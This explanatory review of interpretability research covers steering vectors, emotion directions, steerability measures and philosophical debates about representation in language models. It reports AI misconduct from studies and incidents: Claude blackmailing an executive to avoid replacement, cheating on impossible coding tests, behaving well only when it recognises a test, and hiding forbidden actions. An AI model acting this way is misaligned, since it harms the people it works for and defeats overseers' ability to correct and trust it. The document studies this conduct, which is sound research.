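The directions for different traits are related. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) examined the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The average cosine between their vectors was about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B, but positive and negative values can cancel out in an average. Neuroticism, for example, pointed away from conscientiousness and extraversion. The pattern of cosines was similar in four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. *PERSONA* (2026) also found strongly negative cosines between opposite traits.

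These angles make sense, but they don't show how well a vector will steer. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five worked well as probes but less well for steering. Combining vectors can also weaken their effects. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of style and personality traits. Sometimes both traits were much weaker than when steered separately, but only when neither was a default.

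### A map of emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean for all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties, they also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

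The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers.

The main axis of the emotion vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26% of the variation among them. The second axis accounts for 15% and separates serene states from anger and playful excitement. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on these axes correlated with the ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a sanity check rather than a discovery, because a much simpler model of word meaning might produce the same layout.

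The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, not a character's lasting mood. The researchers looked for a representation of lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of new examples, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues, and testing it on similar dialogues could not reveal this.

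### Steering with emotions

To see whether emotion vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Activities that produced a higher reading on the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced a higher reading on the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

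They then added emotion vectors at the words describing half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises the chance that the model picks an activity over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's reading and an activity's score predicted the effect of steering with that emotion (r = 0.85). This is a success for the account, because readings taken without intervention predicted the effects of intervening. However, the steering was strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation.

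Much weaker steering changed how often the model misbehaved. In one experiment, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this experiment because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another experiment, Claude has to write a program that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible. It can admit that it can't do this, or cheat by writing a program that passes the tests but fails on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated when the added vectors were 5% as long as a typical activation.

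| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. General damage to the model would not explain why steering in opposite directions has opposite effects. But the results for "calm" and "desperate" may not be independent evidence, because the "calm" vector also makes the word "desperate" less likely.

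The map of emotions would not have predicted all of these effects. "Happy" and "sad" lie on opposite sides of its main axis, yet steering towards either reduced blackmail. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths but reduced it at higher ones, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. People might have guessed some of these results from how emotions affect humans. The vectors provided a way to test such guesses, but the map did little to improve them.

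The vectors can reveal influences on the model's behaviour that don't show in its text. When steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat, its written reasoning often showed no clear sign of desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues call such influences "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Why some directions steer better than others

Steering with a difference of means works well for some concepts and hardly at all for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict this from the activations used to compute the vector. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

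SNR = ‖μ‖² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

Here μ is the difference of means, and each variance is the total over all dimensions. Suppose two concepts both have a μ of length 4. If the first concept's activations have a variance of 4 in each class, the ratio is 16/8 = 2. If the second concept's activations have a variance of 16 in each class, the ratio is 16/32 = 0.5, and steering should work less well for that concept.

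Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this on six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer grew as they added more of the vector. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 when they adjusted for differences between datasets or, separately, between layers. The average cosine between μ and the individual differences was nearly as good a predictor. That measure doesn't depend on the length of μ, so the result isn't just due to longer vectors having larger effects.

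To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial activations from a known concept direction and many others that acted as noise. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well μ lined up with the true direction, and almost not at all with how much the directions overlapped. Steering may therefore fail because the examples give a poor estimate of a direction, even when the model has a good one. But the evidence from real models is correlational, and a third factor could affect both the ratio and steerability.

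This result doesn't necessarily contradict AxBench, where probes that detected a concept well often steered badly. AxBench compared methods of finding a direction for the same concept, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used one method and compared concepts. Their ratio is also a stricter test than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can succeed by finding one direction along which the classes differ slightly but consistently, even if the activations vary widely in every other direction.

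The effect of a direction also depends on what later layers do with it. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two latents from a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Both fired on the word "green" and promoted words related to green. On a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

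The researchers found the difference by examining which later latents each one connected to most strongly, giving more weight to connections between latents that tend to fire together. The latent that changed the answer connected to latents for naming colours, including one for outputting the word "green". The other connected to latents for the numerical colour codes used in web design. The researchers therefore tested the second latent on a prompt that asked for the code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue.

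Goel and colleagues then tried to make such predictions automatically. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the latents in each group. Only one latent per group affected the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Given only the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words each latent promoted improved the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections improved it further to 0.355. Even with all three kinds of information, the predictions were often wrong.

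### Side effects

A vector that steers reliably may still make the model worse in other ways. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that earlier work found that steering can make a model less fluent on unrelated tasks. They measured only the scores of multiple-choice options, so they can't rule out that the most effective vectors also damage ordinary writing the most. AxBench, which did score fluency, ranked steering with a vector far below prompting.

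Steering with emotion vectors also involves trade-offs. Steering towards "calm" stopped the blackmail but made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from "happy", "loving" or "calm" reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude disagreed politely. Strong steering towards "loving" made it encourage the belief, while equally strong steering away from "calm" made it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

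Overlap between directions may explain some side effects of steering, such as the added softness when Kozlowski and Boutyline steered words towards "beautiful". Making the directions perpendicular removes the overlap, but *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that doing this for personality traits made steering much less effective. It suggests that the changed directions push activations away from their normal range. The overlap may therefore be part of how the model represents the traits, in which case researchers can't simply remove it.

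Curvature might be another cause of side effects, since moving an activation in a straight line can take it off a curve. *PersonaManifold* (2026) estimated the shape of the space that about 2,000 personas occupy in three models. It concluded that the space is curved and that simple addition therefore doesn't accurately predict how traits combine.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

Knowing the geometry can also help to predict mistakes in an unsteered model. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; presented on the research blog of Harvard's Kempner Institute in November 2026) predicts which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without first running the model on them.

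The prediction rests on superposition. In theory, a decoder can recover overlapping features perfectly if only a few are active at once and there is no noise. With noise, features that overlap strongly become harder to tell apart. Lu and colleagues assume that real models are noisy in this sense, so concepts with similar directions should be hard to combine. They measure the problem as compositional interference:

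CI = largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here n is the number of directions involved, and the sum covers every direction aⱼ other than aᵢ. For example, in the command "jump left twice", the cosine might be 0.6 between "jump" and "left", 0.1 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.2 between "left" and "twice". The sums would then be 0.7 for "jump", 0.8 for "left" and 0.3 for "twice". The largest is 0.8, so the interference would be 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

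Lu and colleagues first tested the measure on small models they had trained to turn such commands into sequences of actions. The models had seen 4% to 80% of the possible commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the most interference and rose almost steadily as the researchers added commands with less. For every model, the measure predicted errors better than the overall error rate did.

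In large language models, they studied questions that require two facts in sequence, and factual questions in different languages. To predict whether a model can name the capital of Spain in Spanish, for example, they compared the direction of the activation for the English phrase "the capital of Spain is" with the main directions along which Spanish texts vary. In both tasks, models answered more accurately when the directions were further apart. Developers could use such predictions to decide which data to collect. Instead of translating everything into Russian, they could start with the topics where the geometry predicts errors in Russian.

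The raw angles mostly reflected the type of prompt and the topic, so Lu and colleagues first grouped similar activations and subtracted each group's average. They also used a validation set with 10% of the examples to choose the layer, so the method still requires some testing. The measure ranks combinations by difficulty but doesn't predict what the wrong answer will be.

It is also unclear whether interference causes the errors. A concept's rarity in the training data might explain both its poorly separated direction and the model's poor accuracy on it. A more direct test would be to change the angle between two concepts and check whether accuracy changes. The formula also treats every overlap as harmful, although Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between related words can be useful.

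### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards that goal had disappointed them. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as cheating on tasks or acting differently during tests.

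The main example is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described this as useful work that did not require anything close to a complete understanding of the model. But researchers have to check such steering for side effects, which could also change the test results.

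Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and steering, and judging them on tasks with measurable results. A task can test whether researchers understand a model, for example by having them use their explanation of its deceptive behaviour to predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. They regret spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, because the accuracy scores didn't show what the autoencoders were useful for. They learned more from practical tests, and now value sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering things nobody was looking for.

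Nanda and colleagues still expect internal evidence to help explain why a model did something harmful, for instance whether it put a security flaw into important code on purpose or by mistake. They no longer expect to understand a model completely enough to rule out deception. They list obstacles including superposition across layers, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the way models compensate when researchers remove a part. They don't think others should stop pursuing complete reverse-engineering, but they regard it as one of several approaches that might work, and think it should also be judged by its results on practical tasks.

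### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but this has proved difficult to achieve. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at several levels of detail.

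DeepMind's team emphasised disappointing progress, while Lindsey emphasises new needs more. Models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation influenced its decision.

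Lindsey expects internal evidence to help with such investigations, with detecting misbehaviour during training and use, and with anticipating how training will affect future models. Translating activations into text has proved easier than explaining the whole mechanism, and Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

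## Do these accounts make model behaviour less mysterious or more?

People who find language models mysterious may wonder how the models encode concepts, how they compute answers, why they behave as they do overall, or whether they understand anything. Progress on one of these questions may not help with the others. Knowing that GPT-2 represents the months in a circle doesn't explain how a model adds six months to August. Tracing that calculation in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't explain why a model flatters one user and corrects another, or show whether it understands what a month is.

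### When does a structure count as a representation?

Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that machine learning researchers use the word "representation" for almost any state between a network's input and its output. In that sense, saying that a model represents Monday explains nothing about its behaviour. Philosophers set stricter conditions. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. Harding (2023) proposed these three conditions in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Geiger and colleagues also use them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) restate them for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

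Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. If all seven weekdays are equally likely, the uncertainty about the day is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. An activation that reveals only whether the day falls on a weekend leaves 1.94 bits, so it carries about 0.9 bits of information about the day.

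In Yetman's version, any amount of information above zero is enough, so this condition alone excludes very little. A street map of Toronto, for example, also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock. But people navigate by the layout of the streets, not the ink, so the map represents only the streets. Use is therefore the main thing that separates representations from everything else that carries information.

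There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line and uses that count, since a probe could read it from the model's activations and intervening on it changed where the model broke lines.

It is harder to show that the count can be wrong. In the test Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, researchers patch information about a property into an activation that lacks it and check whether the model treats the input as if it had the property. Swapping in another count produces this kind of error, because the model then acts as if the line had a different length. But the researchers caused the error, and the same experiment was already used as evidence that the model uses the count.

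An error that arises in ordinary processing would be more convincing. The "@@" example comes close, since those characters disrupt the prediction without changing the line's length. If the count on the curve is then wrong by an amount that explains the bad prediction, the model has miscounted the line's length. If the count is still right, the bad prediction has another cause.

Yetman requires robust behaviour, rather than misrepresentation, for something to count as a representation. The system's use of the information has to make possible behaviour that is related to the property and survives small changes in circumstances, but the behaviour doesn't have to be successful. People who always hold a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and the map still explains where they end up. Wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. When Llama 3.1 8B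 got month questions wrong, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum.

Even when a structure meets all these conditions, researchers still have to work out what it represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction or a curve, from its content, such as Monday. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. Geometry describes the vehicle, and philosophers disagree about what determines the content. On some theories, a direction stands for cats rather than cat-shaped things because of the information it carries. On others, relations among internal states must match those among the things they stand for, as distances on a map match distances in a city.

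Circles of months and maps of cities seem to support the theories based on matching relations, but as with any other candidate for a representation, we need evidence that the model uses them. Word statistics alone put the months in a circle in static word vectors, which perform no calculation with the months.

### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that interpretability research has made one popular view of language models untenable. On that view, a model only matches superficial patterns in its training text, somewhat like a table of which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

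| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State-of-the-world | Separate things, as facts or as parts of a changing situation | The board position in a transformer trained on Othello |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Addition in a one-layer transformer |

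The evidence for the bridge is the weakest of the three. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from the clamping experiment that the model actively exploits the latent. But the experiment clamped the latent far above any level that ordinary text produces, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the latent in normal use. A better test would be to remove the latent and see whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge.

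The Othello model learned only from lists of moves. When the researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, the model still made legal moves in those games. Probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. A sceptic might answer that a classifier could also find the jet stream in a climate model that has no variable for it, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

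Interventions are the best evidence that an Othello-playing model uses its internal record of the board. When researchers changed a disc's colour in that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them resembles the board. This adds little evidence, because they didn't test whether the model uses the arrangement, and an earlier team had seen a fainter version of it with random data.

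One proposed example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first, the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By ablating parts of the network during training, the researchers found that a general method had formed before this jump. The jump came as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

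The general method treats numbers as angles and scores each possible answer c roughly as follows:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each of which sets how fast the angle turns. The right answer scores 1 for every k, because the cosine of zero is 1. With k = 1 alone, the answers on either side of it would score 0.998, too close for a reliable choice. With k = 40, those neighbours score −0.61, but an answer 17 places away scores 0.99. That answer scores only 0.59 with k = 1, so adding the scores gives the right answer a clearly higher total.

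This explanation removes nearly all the mystery about how the network gets its answers. It is short, and it covers sums the network never saw in training. But the network had only one layer and was trained on one task. In larger models, researchers have found numbers arranged in circles and some neurons that add, but they don't have a complete account of how these models do even ordinary arithmetic.

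### Does every network contain an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a general reason to expect more such successes. The world has regularities, so data about it do too. A model that does well on new data must have captured some of these regularities. Its internal steps from input to output are then an implicit explanation of its answers, which interpretability researchers can try to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models also memorise answers and use faulty rules of thumb, so the explanation of a particular answer may be disappointing.

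For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. Suppose one researcher thinks Llama finds the month six months after August by moving around a circle of months, and another thinks it adds 8 and 6 and then converts 14 into February. Both explanations predict "February". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. By this standard the second explanation does better, because the model appears to represent 14 before it answers.

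However, comparing "14" with a list of 4,096 numbers requires a map between them. If that map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm could count as faithful by this standard, a problem called the non-linear representation dilemma.

A network may contain an explanation that is too complicated or too strange for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the assumption that this won't happen. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligent system, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

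Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that either form is true. They also limit the principle to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define. Until someone defines it, anyone could claim that a model nobody can understand falls outside the class, so the principle is hard to test.

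### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz see a limit to how far their examples reduce the mystery, because a large model rarely has a single mechanism for a task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 with others that determine that it ends in 5 or in 95, and together they give 95. To name Michael Jordan's sport, the model combines a pathway that makes all sports more likely with another that makes basketball more likely and other sports less so. Even the Othello model combines its record of the board with narrow rules, such as one that applies only after a move to a particular square.

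Some of these mechanisms work poorly and can override better ones. Researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, whatever the argument is about. But other mechanisms respond to implausible content and interfere with this circuit, so models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit.

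Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's good behaviour isn't enough to justify trusting it. A right answer could come from a general principle or from many shallow rules that happen to agree, and only the principle would be reliable in new situations. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases.

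A network can combine several mechanisms and still be understandable. The small adding network combines five separate scores, but its parts all follow from one formula, so a person who knows the formula can predict what they will do together. Beckmann and Queloz count this network as their best example of principled understanding. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a large model's mechanisms combine. Each mechanism that researchers identify makes one computation clearer, but it also adds to the list of things that might determine the next answer.

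Researchers may be able to sort the mechanisms without explaining each one. In a 2025 study described by Beckmann and Queloz, Merullo and colleagues measured how much a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights used for many kinds of text raises this average more than changing weights used for only a few. Removing the weights used for only a few stopped the model from reciting memorised passages and made it worse at answering questions from memory. The model mostly kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied text.

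The gap between mechanisms and overall behaviour matters most when a model does something harmful. Pierucci and colleagues recount several incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude models were doing security exercises that were meant to be simulated and offline, but a configuration error let them reach other people's real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, clearer evidence of the truth should have stopped them, but it didn't reliably do so. Anthropic therefore warned against inferring Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning alone. The company's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

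### Features without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues think some of the difficulty may lie in our concepts. In their terms, researchers designate a structure when they can say where it is, when it is active and what happens when they change it, and interpret it when they can say what it represents. A xeno-representation is a structure that a model uses but that no human concept adequately describes.

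All the examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising turn in a piece of music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes what they share, but the model might be tracking something more exact that people have no word for.

Such features may exist even though interpretability papers report so many familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is because researchers mostly look for concepts they already have. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers still often judge the results by whether people can name the features. The published findings are therefore a biased sample and weak evidence for Explanatory Optimism.

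A biased search hasn't necessarily missed anything. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that stay the same across many texts and have consistent effects on behaviour, but whose descriptions are vague or conflicting. This pattern could also arise because a sparse autoencoder has merged several ordinary features, or because researchers haven't yet thought of the right description. The inputs to the neuron that first detected "iy" and later "do it yourself" might have looked unrelated if Cammarata hadn't tracked it during training.

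Xeno-representations are also easier to reconcile with Explanatory Optimism than they seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have concepts that people don't yet have, and use "alien concepts" only for those that people could never grasp. Pierucci and colleagues define xeno-representations relative to the concepts people already have, and hope that some will eventually become understandable. People acquire new concepts all the time, so today's xeno-representation could be in a textbook in ten years. Only concepts that people still couldn't grasp after a serious effort to learn them would count against Explanatory Optimism.

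### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has more properties than people can describe. They treat a property as a set of internal states, and the model has the property whenever it is in one of those states. A network with three on-off units has 8 possible states. Each state can be in or out of a set, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. In general, N states allow 2ᴺ properties.

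If activations could take any real value, there would be infinitely many states, and Cantor's theorem implies that the properties of those states could not all appear in a numbered list, even an endless one. All finite descriptions can be listed in order of length, so some properties would have no finite description. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and every property can be described by listing the states that have it. For most properties, however, no description is much shorter than such a list, which would be far too long to be useful.

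The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to systems nobody finds mysterious. A thermostat that stores the temperature as a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible states and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible properties, nearly all of which have no short description. The thermostat uses one of these properties, whether the temperature is below the setting.

The infinite version of the argument has another weakness, which is that no real network could use a property that has no finite description. A network's weights and the program that runs it are both finite, and together they completely describe every distinction the network makes. The weights may fill terabytes, which is too much for a person to grasp. Whether a shorter description exists depends on what the model has learned, and we can't determine that by counting possible properties. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that which properties trained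 models use is an empirical question.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this kind of research won't make model behaviour less mysterious. They compare large models to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they suggest, developers could have built a far smaller model. A summary also leaves out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

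The essay then reviews the field's record. In one study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used different texts. DeepMind researchers took months to find the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled a single task, and those parts worked less well when the question format changed slightly. The essay also cites Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. It concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

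The argument about size is persuasive against summarising a whole model, but less so against explaining one behaviour at a time. An account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines can be short without implying that the whole model could be small, because the model does much else. That account also led the researchers to test "@@", a rare case that few people would have thought to try from the model's output alone.

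Google DeepMind and Anthropic later changed their priorities, which supports the sceptics' doubts about complete reverse-engineering. But Anthropic uses interpretability tools to monitor its models, so the benefits of the research are no longer close to zero.

The essay's proposal overlaps with much of the research it might seem to reject. It recommends representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons, for example to make a model more honest. Work on truth directions and persona vectors takes this approach. The essay argues against attempts to explain models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism doesn't have to be small. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. In the same way, a direction in activation space can be part of a mechanism as much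 as a neuron can.

Williams and colleagues object instead that interpretability researchers make too little use of behavioural tests. Philosophers who study mechanisms have long held that an investigation starts with a careful description of what needs explaining. Researchers should map where a model starts to fail and look for patterns of error that only certain algorithms would produce. For example, if Llama adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month, its mistakes should depend on how hard the conversion is. Such tests can rule out explanations before anyone examines the model's internals, but researchers still need interventions as well.

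Williams and colleagues also question whether a model has one correct division into parts. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits one latent into several, researchers often treat this as a problem because they assume that the model has a fixed set of true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it, but maintain that there is a single ideal explanation for it to approximate. If Williams and colleagues are right, some disagreements over which dictionary is correct have no answer, and researchers should compare dictionaries by what they help people predict and change.

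A complete account of a model's activations could still leave its behaviour in use partly unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people interact with models through larger systems, where software may call a model many times, give it tools or connect it to other models. Some of what such a system does depends on how its parts interact.

### Is it only geometry?

The fact that a language model's internals can be described geometrically doesn't show that the model understands nothing. A brain can be described the same way, by treating the firing rates of all its neurons as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Some people conclude that a model understands nothing because there is only geometry inside it, but this assumes that nothing describable as geometry can understand, which would mean that people don't understand anything either.

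Someone who argues that models don't understand because their concepts are "only" geometry could reply that people also have bodies, experiences and direct contact with the things they talk about. These may be good reasons to deny that models understand, but they would be equally good if models stored concepts in some other way, so the geometry adds nothing to the argument. The word "only" also blurs the difference between the form of a representation and what it represents, since a map made of ink on paper can still represent Toronto.

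Beckmann and Queloz reject a similar argument, that language models can only predict because they are trained to predict the next token. They answer that a training task reveals little about how a network carries it out. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, and it developed a record of the board because this helped it predict them.

It is also a mistake to infer that a model understands the world because its activations mirror the world, with cities laid out as on a map and months in a circle. A printed map also mirrors the layout of cities without understanding anything. Beckmann and Queloz avoid this mistake by also asking whether the model uses the structure and whether it handles new cases.

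Their conclusion still depends on treating understanding as a grasp of connections. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could accept every experiment they cite and still reject the conclusion. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but takes no position on whether those representations amount to beliefs or understanding, or whether they are about the world or only about text.

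The same caution applies to lying. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the usual philosophical definition, people lie when they assert something they don't believe. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is not in itself a belief, and a false output could be a mistake, a joke or part of a story. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed criteria for beliefs in language models that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Researchers can use these criteria to assess how closely a model's internal states resemble beliefs without first settling whether it has a mind.

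Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding in a similar way. They ask whether the mechanism behind a particular answer was a memorised phrase, a shallow rule or a general method. The kind of mechanism can differ between two questions put to the same model, and more than one kind can contribute to the same reply.
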